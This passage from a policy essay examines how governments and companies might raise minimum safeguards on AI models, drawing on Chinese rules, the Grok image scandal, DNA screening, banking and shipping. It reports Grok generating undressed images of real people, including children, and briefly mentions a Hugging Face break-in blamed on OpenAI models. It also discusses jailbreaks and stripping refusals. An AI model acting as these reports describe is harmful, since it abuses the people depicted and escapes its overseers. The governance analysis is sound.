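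The second group of questions, which a provider should answer, is a sensible feature that Western rules lack. These questions cover topics such as Chinese politics, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by refusing everything that mentions a sensitive subject. A similar test with questions from security researchers would have caught the high refusal rates that Campbell and colleagues found for defenders.

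The test questions that a service should refuse under TC260-003 cover 17 risks in two categories, violations of "core socialist values" and discrimination. TC260-003 also includes a general instruction for providers to watch for people using AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but these dangers are not among the 17. A service could therefore pass the refusal test and still help anyone who asks for an exploit.

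The Measures apply to services offered to the public inside China, and exclude organisations that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public there. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the authorities can have it blocked. DeepSeek's app therefore has to pass the test, but the weights that a programmer in Texas downloads do not. The standard also applies to a whole service, so a provider can reach 95% with a filter that doesn't come with the weights. In China Unicom's test, R1 refused only about two-thirds of the risky questions.

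Chinese regulators have good practical reasons for this division. They want to control what reaches the Chinese public, and they can do so by supervising a limited number of large services. Refusals built into exported weights would do little to help. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that some of the political training survives export anyway. Users abroad therefore get the refusals Beijing cares most about and fewer of those that would protect against cyberattacks.

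### Whether Beijing will restrict open weights

China could do more than any other country to raise the minimum safeguards on downloadable models, because its companies make most of the best ones. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop these companies from releasing weights, and infers that the government did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

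In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with some observers' conclusion that this committed China to open weights whatever the risks. In the same speech, Xi called for stronger risk awareness and for keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed by urging better measures against loss of control. Chinese leaders have long paired development with security, and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models. Webster thinks Beijing wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

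This second reading fits what the government did before and after the speech. It had already discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, as Reuters reported that month. Then on 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malware on their own.

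The draft would cover large models that meet any of three conditions: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. These figures come from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, as reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, is far below the size threshold. The third condition is relative, so a model could leave the controlled group without becoming less dangerous, because ten more capable models had been released.

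The draft restricts open weights much less than its thresholds suggest. Companies that publish technology as open source would get a licence automatically, in a process the commerce ministry's spokesperson described as close to reporting and exporting at the same time. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or programming interface, because the ministry doesn't count this as exporting technology. Under MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the controls would not apply to anything already public, so a model's weights would become exempt once its developer had published them.

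Two parts of the proposal could matter more. It would ban exporting technology for AI-driven malware generation and restrict technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. If officials applied these entries to general models that are very good at hacking, they would have a legal basis for stopping a release. But the ministry seems to have specialised tools in mind, and an ordinary coding model can do some of the same work.

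Companies also have to register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, a rule that took effect immediately. They must give the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open-source release, according to the state-affiliated account. Through registration, the government learns what is about to leave the country, which it would need to know if it wanted to intervene. Registration doesn't require a safety test. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have published a final version by early December.

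Observers can only speculate about what would change Beijing's mind. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents with open models, since anyone who wants to reach a large audience in China faces layers of identity checks and surveillance. A serious cyber threat to China's own interests seems a more likely trigger. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models approach the risks of Claude Mythos, China may decide, as the US has, that they are too dangerous to release.

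Chinese companies gain a lot from releasing their models openly. Doing so attracts users, investors and staff. It also lets other people supply the chips to run the models, which matters because American export controls have made chips scarce in China. Tighter controls could therefore make Chinese developers more reluctant to switch to hosted services, where their safeguards would work better.

### Grok's images of real people

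The clearest case of governments making a permissive developer add safeguards involves Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. They could ask by replying to somebody's post, and Grok would publish the result. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reported that over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some of the images on X showed children.

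Governments reacted within days. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked X and xAI how they were protecting users, according to The Record. Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

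X first limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. This made users easier to identify but left the tools working, and critics accused the company of making money from abuse. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to subscribers too, but only where such images are illegal, according to Crowell's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Bellissens, 2026).

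At least at first, the change apparently limited Grok's public posts more than what users could generate in private. Reuters reported in early February that the flood of images from Grok's public account had stopped. But when its reporters asked the Grok chatbot directly for sexualised images of people, it still produced them in most cases, even after the reporters said the people had not consented. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

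This partial result came quickly. X made its main change about nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, while Ofcom's investigation was still open. It could act that fast because Grok is a hosted service, so xAI had to change only its own copy. Regulators knew which company to contact and could see the harmful images on a public website. They could also threaten the company's revenue and its access to their countries, whether or not xAI agreed that the images were a problem.

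The EU has since amended the AI Act to explicitly ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. Under the ban, a provider no longer has to operate a large social network for European regulators to act against it over such images.

The case also counts against the simplest objection to refusals, that they are pointless if a permissive tool is available anywhere. Free image models that could undress people had existed for years, but Grok's weak safeguards still made a large difference because Grok reduced the effort from installing software to typing a reply. When many people would misuse a tool on impulse, a refusal by the most convenient service prevents harm even if determined people can go elsewhere. This is less reassuring for biological weapons, where a few determined people could do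 most of the damage.

### If Grok's image model had been a download

If xAI had published the weights of the same image model and people had run it at home, Ofcom could still have ordered the company to stop distributing the weights, but a filter added later would not have affected existing copies. Regulators would also have seen less, because the images would have appeared in private chats and on scattered websites with no sign of which model had made them.

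Bengio and colleagues found, for example, that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making child sexual abuse material with AI. This material is already illegal almost everywhere, and police pursue it vigorously. The law can punish people who make or share it, but police have to find them one at a time.

The new European ban has the same limit. It applies to those who supply AI systems or use them professionally. The AI Act generally places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so ordinary criminal law has to deal with them.

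Regulators would have more success with the companies that sit between the maker of a modified model and its users. Most people download such a model from a repository such as Hugging Face or pay a website that runs it for them. A regulator can order a repository to delete copies built for abuse, and can have a website blocked or cut off from card payments. This might make a beginner give up, though a skilled user could still find the file elsewhere. General-purpose models are harder to regulate this way, because a company like Hugging Face may also need a copy stripped of its refusals to investigate an attack.

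## Comparison cases: DNA synthesis, banking and shipping

Governments dealt with careless foreign suppliers long before they had to regulate AI models. A DNA synthesis company, bank or ship registry that skips its checks can attract customers that stricter ones turn away. In all three industries, countries with strict rules found ways to put pressure on suppliers outside their jurisdiction, with mixed results.

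### DNA synthesis

A researcher can send a genetic sequence to a company and get the DNA by post. Because the sequence could belong to a dangerous virus, careful companies screen the order and the customer. Many of the largest companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have followed a common voluntary protocol since 2009.

The size of the market outside the consortium depends on what one counts. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) put the unscreened share at about 20%. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. The two figures can both be right, because consortium members are large and some other companies may screen without announcing it.

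Consortium members were not reliably careful either. In a test made public in 2024, 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus that they should have caught, so an attacker would have had little need to search for a permissive supplier. According to Zakaria and colleagues, the 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members (92%), which leaves 24 of the 25 other companies (96%).

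The result describes screening as it was in October 2023, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) says that experts hotly debated the test's method, but that several unpublished studies also found screening inadequate. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field, wrote the IFP report and helped with one of the unpublished studies.

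DNA synthesis companies have little commercial reason to screen well, because the public gets the benefit and nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. Checking a customer by hand costs about $14, or 7% to 20% of the price of a typical gene-length order. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut this cost to $1.18, less than 2% of the price. That makes careful screening much more affordable, but a company still saves money by skipping it.

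#### Whether one careless company undoes the rest

IFP disputes that DNA screening is a weakest-link problem. Besides blocking orders, screening can deter people from placing them and help the police find those who do. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. In cities that adopted LoJack, car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

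A simplified version of IFP's model shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that a share c of companies screen, that screening catches a dangerous order with probability e, and that an attacker who is caught stops for good with probability r, whether through arrest or discouragement. Otherwise the attacker tries another company at random. The chance of eventually getting the DNA is

(1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r)).

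With e at 90% and r at 50%, the results are as follows.

| Companies that screen | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chance of success by only five points, while going from 80% to 100% lowers it by 26. In IFP's fuller model, too, patchy screening gives almost no protection, but protection improves quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. The essay recommends a target of 80%.

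But if being caught has no consequences, r is zero and the attacker can keep trying until an order gets through. An attacker who knows which company doesn't screen will also succeed, whatever the others do. IFP therefore advises against publishing lists of companies that screen, which would help attackers avoid them.

#### American, British and European rules in 2026

The US government has used its research budget to get DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a rule requiring researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. Suppliers could simply declare that they screened.

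A stricter policy replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers will need certification and must use screening software verified by NIST, the US standards agency. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

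The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones will have to refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised. This puts a check inside equipment that the customer owns, which no AI law has done for downloaded models. But the policy doesn't require changes to machines already in use, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those machines, but doesn't require it.

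The policy doesn't apply to private laboratories or individuals without federal funding, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have asked for mandatory screening in an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). American DNA manufacturers also signed the letter, and they have a commercial reason to want the law because it would impose the same costs on their less careful competitors.

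Britain has had detailed but voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. In August 2026, ministers were considering making screening a legal requirement, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The EU's proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) don't expect the act to be adopted until 2027. China has no national mandate, though some of its largest providers belong to the consortium. About a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are Chinese.

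American buyers could raise standards abroad sooner than foreign laws do. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30% to 40% of DNA purchases worldwide, and that requirements for selling in the US could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. IFP describes a German company that began using better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a rule for buyers can change a supplier that the government doesn't regulate. However, buyers have to know which suppliers qualify, and an attacker can use that information to find the others.

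### Banking and the Financial Action Task Force

Banks are supposed to find out who their customers are and report suspicious payments. A money launderer refused by a careful bank can try one in a country that doesn't enforce those rules. In 1989 the G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to write a common standard, now 40 Recommendations. Officials from other countries review each country's laws and, under methods adopted in 2013, how well those laws work. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they fix them, and the highest-risk countries on a "black list".

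The FATF can't fine a country, but its lists make foreign banks wary. A bank in a small country usually needs an account at a large foreign bank, called a correspondent bank, to make payments in dollars or euros. The correspondent may demand more information about payments from a listed country, or close the account.

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, had licensed some 400 banks that existed only on paper. The FATF put Nauru on its first blacklist in 2000 and called for countermeasures the following year. Nauru then abolished the banks, and the FATF removed it from the list in 2005.

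Economists disagree about how much listing usually reduces the flow of money into a country. In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used records of payments between banks and found a smaller effect. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. Robert Kudrle (2009) found that blacklisting had no consistent effect on investment in tax havens.

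These studies measure the pressure on a country, not the amount of laundering, and much of the lost money was presumably legitimate. Listing does seem to make governments change their laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. The FATF itself reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to make them work.

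There is much less evidence that laundering fell. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about 2.7% of world GDP in 2009, and that authorities seized around 0.2% of that money. No comparable series of estimates goes back far enough to show whether the FATF reduced laundering.

The best evidence that money moved comes from research on tax evasion. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, examined more than 300 information-sharing treaties that tax havens signed under pressure from the G20. Deposits moved from havens that had signed many treaties to havens that had signed few, and the total held offshore hardly changed. Later, more than 100 jurisdictions began to exchange account information automatically, and the EU Tax Observatory estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in a decade. As with DNA screening,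 partial coverage mostly moved the problem elsewhere, and nearly complete coverage reduced it.

The careless suppliers can also be in rich countries. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Almost half the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the international standard for identifying customers more often than firms in rich countries such as the US, whose governments had done most to write it.

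### Shipping and port inspections

A ship is mainly subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can usually choose the flag. Some countries register foreign ships for a fee, with low taxes and sometimes lax supervision. Critics call these flags of convenience. The three biggest such registries, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, together have over 40% of the world's shipping tonnage.

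In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors check ships against international conventions and can detain a dangerous one until its owner repairs it. They apply the same standard to ships from countries that never signed the conventions, so an owner can't avoid an inspection by registering the ship in one of those countries.

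The Paris group also ranks flags by their ships' record over three years. It treats a detention rate of 7% as the yardstick and allows for chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N).

A flag whose ships have had 500 inspections goes on the black list if they led to 45 or more detentions, on the white list if they led to 25 or fewer, and on the grey list otherwise. Inspectors use a ship's flag, among other factors, to decide how often to board it. They inspect high-risk ships every five to six months and low-risk ships every two to three years. If a ship is detained repeatedly, ports can ban it from the whole region, for three months the first time.

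Shipowners therefore lose time and money when their registry has a bad record, which gives them a reason to leave it. Liberia and the Marshall Islands still compete for foreign owners, but both have been on the white list for years.

Detentions fell from 9.5% of inspections in 2000 to 3.3% in 2010, and were around 4% in 2023. Newer ships and changes in how inspectors choose which ships to inspect may explain part of the fall. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) used Swedish records to study the effect of inspections more directly, and found 63% fewer faults at a ship's next inspection. Some owners responded by changing flags, but a ship with a new flag still has to pass inspection in the same ports.

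Port inspections raise standards for ships that trade with the inspecting countries, but they have little effect on ships that trade only between other countries. Since Western countries restricted Russian oil exports in 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers, many with doubtful insurance and some flying false flags, have carried the oil to buyers elsewhere.

### Why careless suppliers complied

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argues that flag states raised their standards when keeping them low would have excluded their ships from something valuable. Nauru needed access to other countries' banks, Liberia needed access to other countries' ports, and the German DNA company wanted American-funded customers.

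Exclusion works best when it is conditional. The FATF takes countries off its lists when they fix their laws, and ports release ships after repairs, so a supplier that complies gets something in return. Permanent exclusion gives it a reason to find other banks, ports or customers. Exclusion also depends on the supplier continuing to need access. A ship that passes inspection today will be back in port next month, and a bank has to clear payments every day.

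### Control points for AI

Developers need computing power for every new model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which can be counted and are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Countries that control this supply could sell or rent chips only to developers that meet a safeguard standard.

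American export controls on chips, by contrast, depend mainly on the buyer's country and intended use, so a Chinese developer gets no more chips by filtering its training data or strengthening its refusals. The controls may slow a permissive developer, but they also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which would weaken any safeguard condition the US later attached to chip sales.

Restricting chips gives less leverage over developers that need relatively few of them, as DeepSeek did for R1. Stripping the refusals from a finished model takes far fewer chips, so a rule strict enough to catch people who do this would also catch thousands of students and small businesses.

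Cloud companies could check customers who run AI models, as banks check theirs. Most people who want to run a model as large as Kimi K3 privately would have to rent the chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Identity checks would help the police trace an attacker after an attack, but a cloud company usually can't see what a customer asks a model. Attackers could also rent from a company in another country or use a smaller model on their own machine.

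Model-sharing sites are easier to pressure because they are public and need income. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. By July, according to 404 Media, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. The payment companies got Civitai to change its rules within weeks, but they had no control over the copies users had already saved.

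The comparison fails mainly because a model's weights can be copied. A careless DNA company has to mail each order, and a substandard ship has to dock before it can unload, but weights can spread to thousands of computers without passing through customs or a bank. Control points can still affect the developer, which needs chips, customers and investors for its next model, but they have to do so before it releases the weights.

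The argument that partial coverage is enough also applies poorly to AI. DNA screening can deter attackers who don't know which companies screen and fear being reported to the police. With downloadable AI models, attackers know which ones to use and r in the formula above is zero, so the weakest-link result holds again. Hosted models are closer to DNA companies, because their providers can ban users or report them to the police.

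Pressure from buyers is therefore most promising for hosted models with poor safeguards. xAI, for example, won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. If the government bought only from companies whose models met a standard like FAR.AI's, xAI would have a financial reason to make Grok harder to jailbreak for everyone. The same rule would have little effect on a developer that gives away its weights and doesn't sell to Western governments.

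In biology, governments can also control something attackers need whichever model they use. IFP reports that its authors and their research partners compared more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, and found synthetic DNA the most promising. A beginner helped by the most permissive model would probably still have to order synthetic DNA, so mandatory screening of orders could prevent some of the harm that strict developers' refusals no longer can. Cyberattacks have no equivalent bottleneck, since an attacker with a capable model may need only a computer and an internet connection.

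## International agreements on AI safeguards

Governments have not agreed on safety standards for AI models like those that let port inspectors detain substandard ships. To raise the level of protection above what the most permissive developers of capable models now provide, an agreement would have to cover those developers, set minimum safeguards, and include a way to check compliance. None of the efforts since 2024 does all three.

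| Effort | Does it cover the most permissive developers? | Does it set a minimum level of safeguards? | Does anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Some of them | No, each company sets its own limits | No official body does |
| Chinese industry commitments (2024) | Several, including DeepSeek | No | Mostly the companies themselves |
| Network of government testing bodies | Members can test any public model | No | Members can publish results but can't enforce anything |
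| US-China dialogue (2026) | The two governments have authority over most of them | No | No |
| OpenAI's proposal (November 2026) | Only if they agree to join | Possibly, for the most capable models | Not settled |

### What companies promised in 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Four more joined later. The 20 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral, as well as three Chinese developers: Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

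Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to explain how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't keep a model below that level, it would not develop or release it. It also promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The promise not to release a dangerous model goes further than California's law, which only makes large developers follow their own published plans. But the companies choose their own thresholds, so two of them can keep the same promise with very different safeguards.

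METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies in 2025. All 12 had signed in Seoul, so 60% of the signatories had kept their promise to publish a policy, which was the easiest promise to check. None of the three Chinese signatories had. Publishing a policy didn't guarantee strong safeguards, since xAI was one of the 12 and its Grok 4.5 was cheap to jailbreak.

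In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found a good deal of overlap with the Seoul commitments. But the Chinese companies did not commit to a threshold beyond which they would withhold a model.

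DeepSeek released R1 about a month after signing. The model's weak refusals didn't clearly break any promise, because DeepSeek had agreed to test its models but hadn't agreed to reach a particular result. A company could test a model thoroughly, find that its refusals were weak, and release it anyway.

### Testing across borders

Governments have made more progress on joint testing. Ten members, including the US, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. In a first trial that November, they tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model, on its general knowledge, tendency to make up answers and skill in several languages. Later rounds covered AI agents. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It develops common testing methods but has no authority over developers.

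China does not belong to the network, though it has had a counterpart body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, since February 2025. The network's members can still test Chinese models, because a foreign government does not need a developer's permission to test a publicly available model. Such testing has an advantage over voluntary commitments, which cover only the companies that sign.

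The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 shows how quickly such testing can be done. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

A standard could use that interval by requiring developers to launch a hosted version first, give outside testers a fixed time to examine it, and release the weights only if the model passed. But neither institute had a pass mark to apply or the power to make Moonshot wait.

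Seven days was also only enough time for a narrow test. The two institutes examined cyber skills but not biology. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their usual tests, and they based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They didn't estimate the cost of removing the model's refusals. An agreement would have to give testers more time, or early access to the weights.

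### The US-China talks of 2026

Nearly all the developers that matter most to this question are in the US and China, so an agreement between the two countries could do more than any other. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese and US officials held a first formal dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade talks in the US. The talks were mainly about tariffs. On AI, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on creating a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

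Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He probably overstated the agreement, since The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. That month, Trump also said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

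The US and Chinese governments published almost identical versions of their agreement on 26 September, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither version mentions misuse, refusals or open weights, or includes any action for developers to take.

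*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, describes what China and the United States might discuss next. A source close to the Chinese negotiators said time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specifics in November. The article suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also recommends giving more countries a say.

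Bessent seemed to have similar hopes. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has publicly come to discussing what developers should do before releasing a model. Sharing test methods would help, because two governments can't hold developers to the same standard if they measure safeguards differently. But each could adopt the other's tests and still let its companies release a model that failed them.

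### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong AI regulation. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but doesn't mention minimum guardrails.

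The most specific result was about weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A rule about how armies use AI also doesn't affect what a commercial model will do for a criminal.

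It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate meeting. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But five days after the leaders met, the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for November, and neither government seems to have published a record of that round by early December. If officials did meet, they announced no standard for developers.

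In the Caixin opinion piece, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel can do

Suppose a gang uses a retrained copy of an open-weight model to shut down hospitals in Ohio. American officials warn Beijing through the new channel, and Chinese hospitals fix the same weakness before the gang reaches them. The warning prevents some harm, but the gang still has its copy and anyone else can download another. The channel also places no new duty on the developer, even if its next model is just as easy to misuse.

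A minimum standard would apply before any attack. It might require a developer to show that easily found jailbreaks don't make its model give usable help with an attack on a hospital network, or to withhold the model's weights if cheap retraining restores that help.

It isn't clear that the channel would cover the hospital case. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments have not explained which incidents are serious enough to report. By mid-November they hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天 writes mainly about models that escape or get out of control. The Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI's models were responsible, would fit that description better than an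 attack in which a model did what a criminal asked.

The channel could still help prepare a standard. 玉渊谭天 argues that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of reported cases. If both governments kept reporting attacks that used the same few models, each would find it harder to claim that weak safeguards were harmless. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, though, so that record would grow slowly.

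### Proposals between companies

Companies can agree on safeguards without waiting for their governments. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. If the developers agreed on what "adequate" meant, the requirement would be a minimum standard for the most capable models.

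OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model that gives it a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, but to compare models, developers would have to use the same text and correct for the different ways their models divide it into pieces.

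Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Such training can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

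Perplexity is an even poorer measure of misuse risk. If Moonshot removes hacking material from its training data, its model may become much less dangerous while predicting most text as well as before. A limit meant to reduce misuse would have to be based on separate tests of dangerous skills, like those DeepSeek uses to assign models to tiers.

A limit on the leaders also doesn't raise the safeguards of the developers behind them. In the earlier example of six releases, the strongest open-weight model rose from 60 to 90 in a year while the leading closed model rose from 90 to 102. If the closed developers had agreed to stop at 90 while the open-weight developers continued, the protected margin would have fallen to zero by month 12. The limit would have kept everyone, including attackers, from getting a model at 102. But the stricter developers' refusals would no longer have protected anything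 unless the open-weight developers had accepted the same conditions. The example may be too pessimistic, because followers learn from the leaders' methods and outputs and might slow down if the leaders stopped.

Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users with requests about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its o3 and o4-mini models. The two companies nearly went ahead with another plan for such tests.

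Competitors are useful testers because each has the skill to find the other's mistakes and a reason to look for them. They also have a reason to exaggerate, but this matters less if both publish their methods. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, were already among the stricter developers. The same exercise would do more to raise the minimum standard if xAI, Moonshot or DeepSeek took part and agreed to fix what the testers found before releasing a model. Competition law may be another obstacle, at least to joint limits, because regulators are suspicious of rivals who agree to limit their products.

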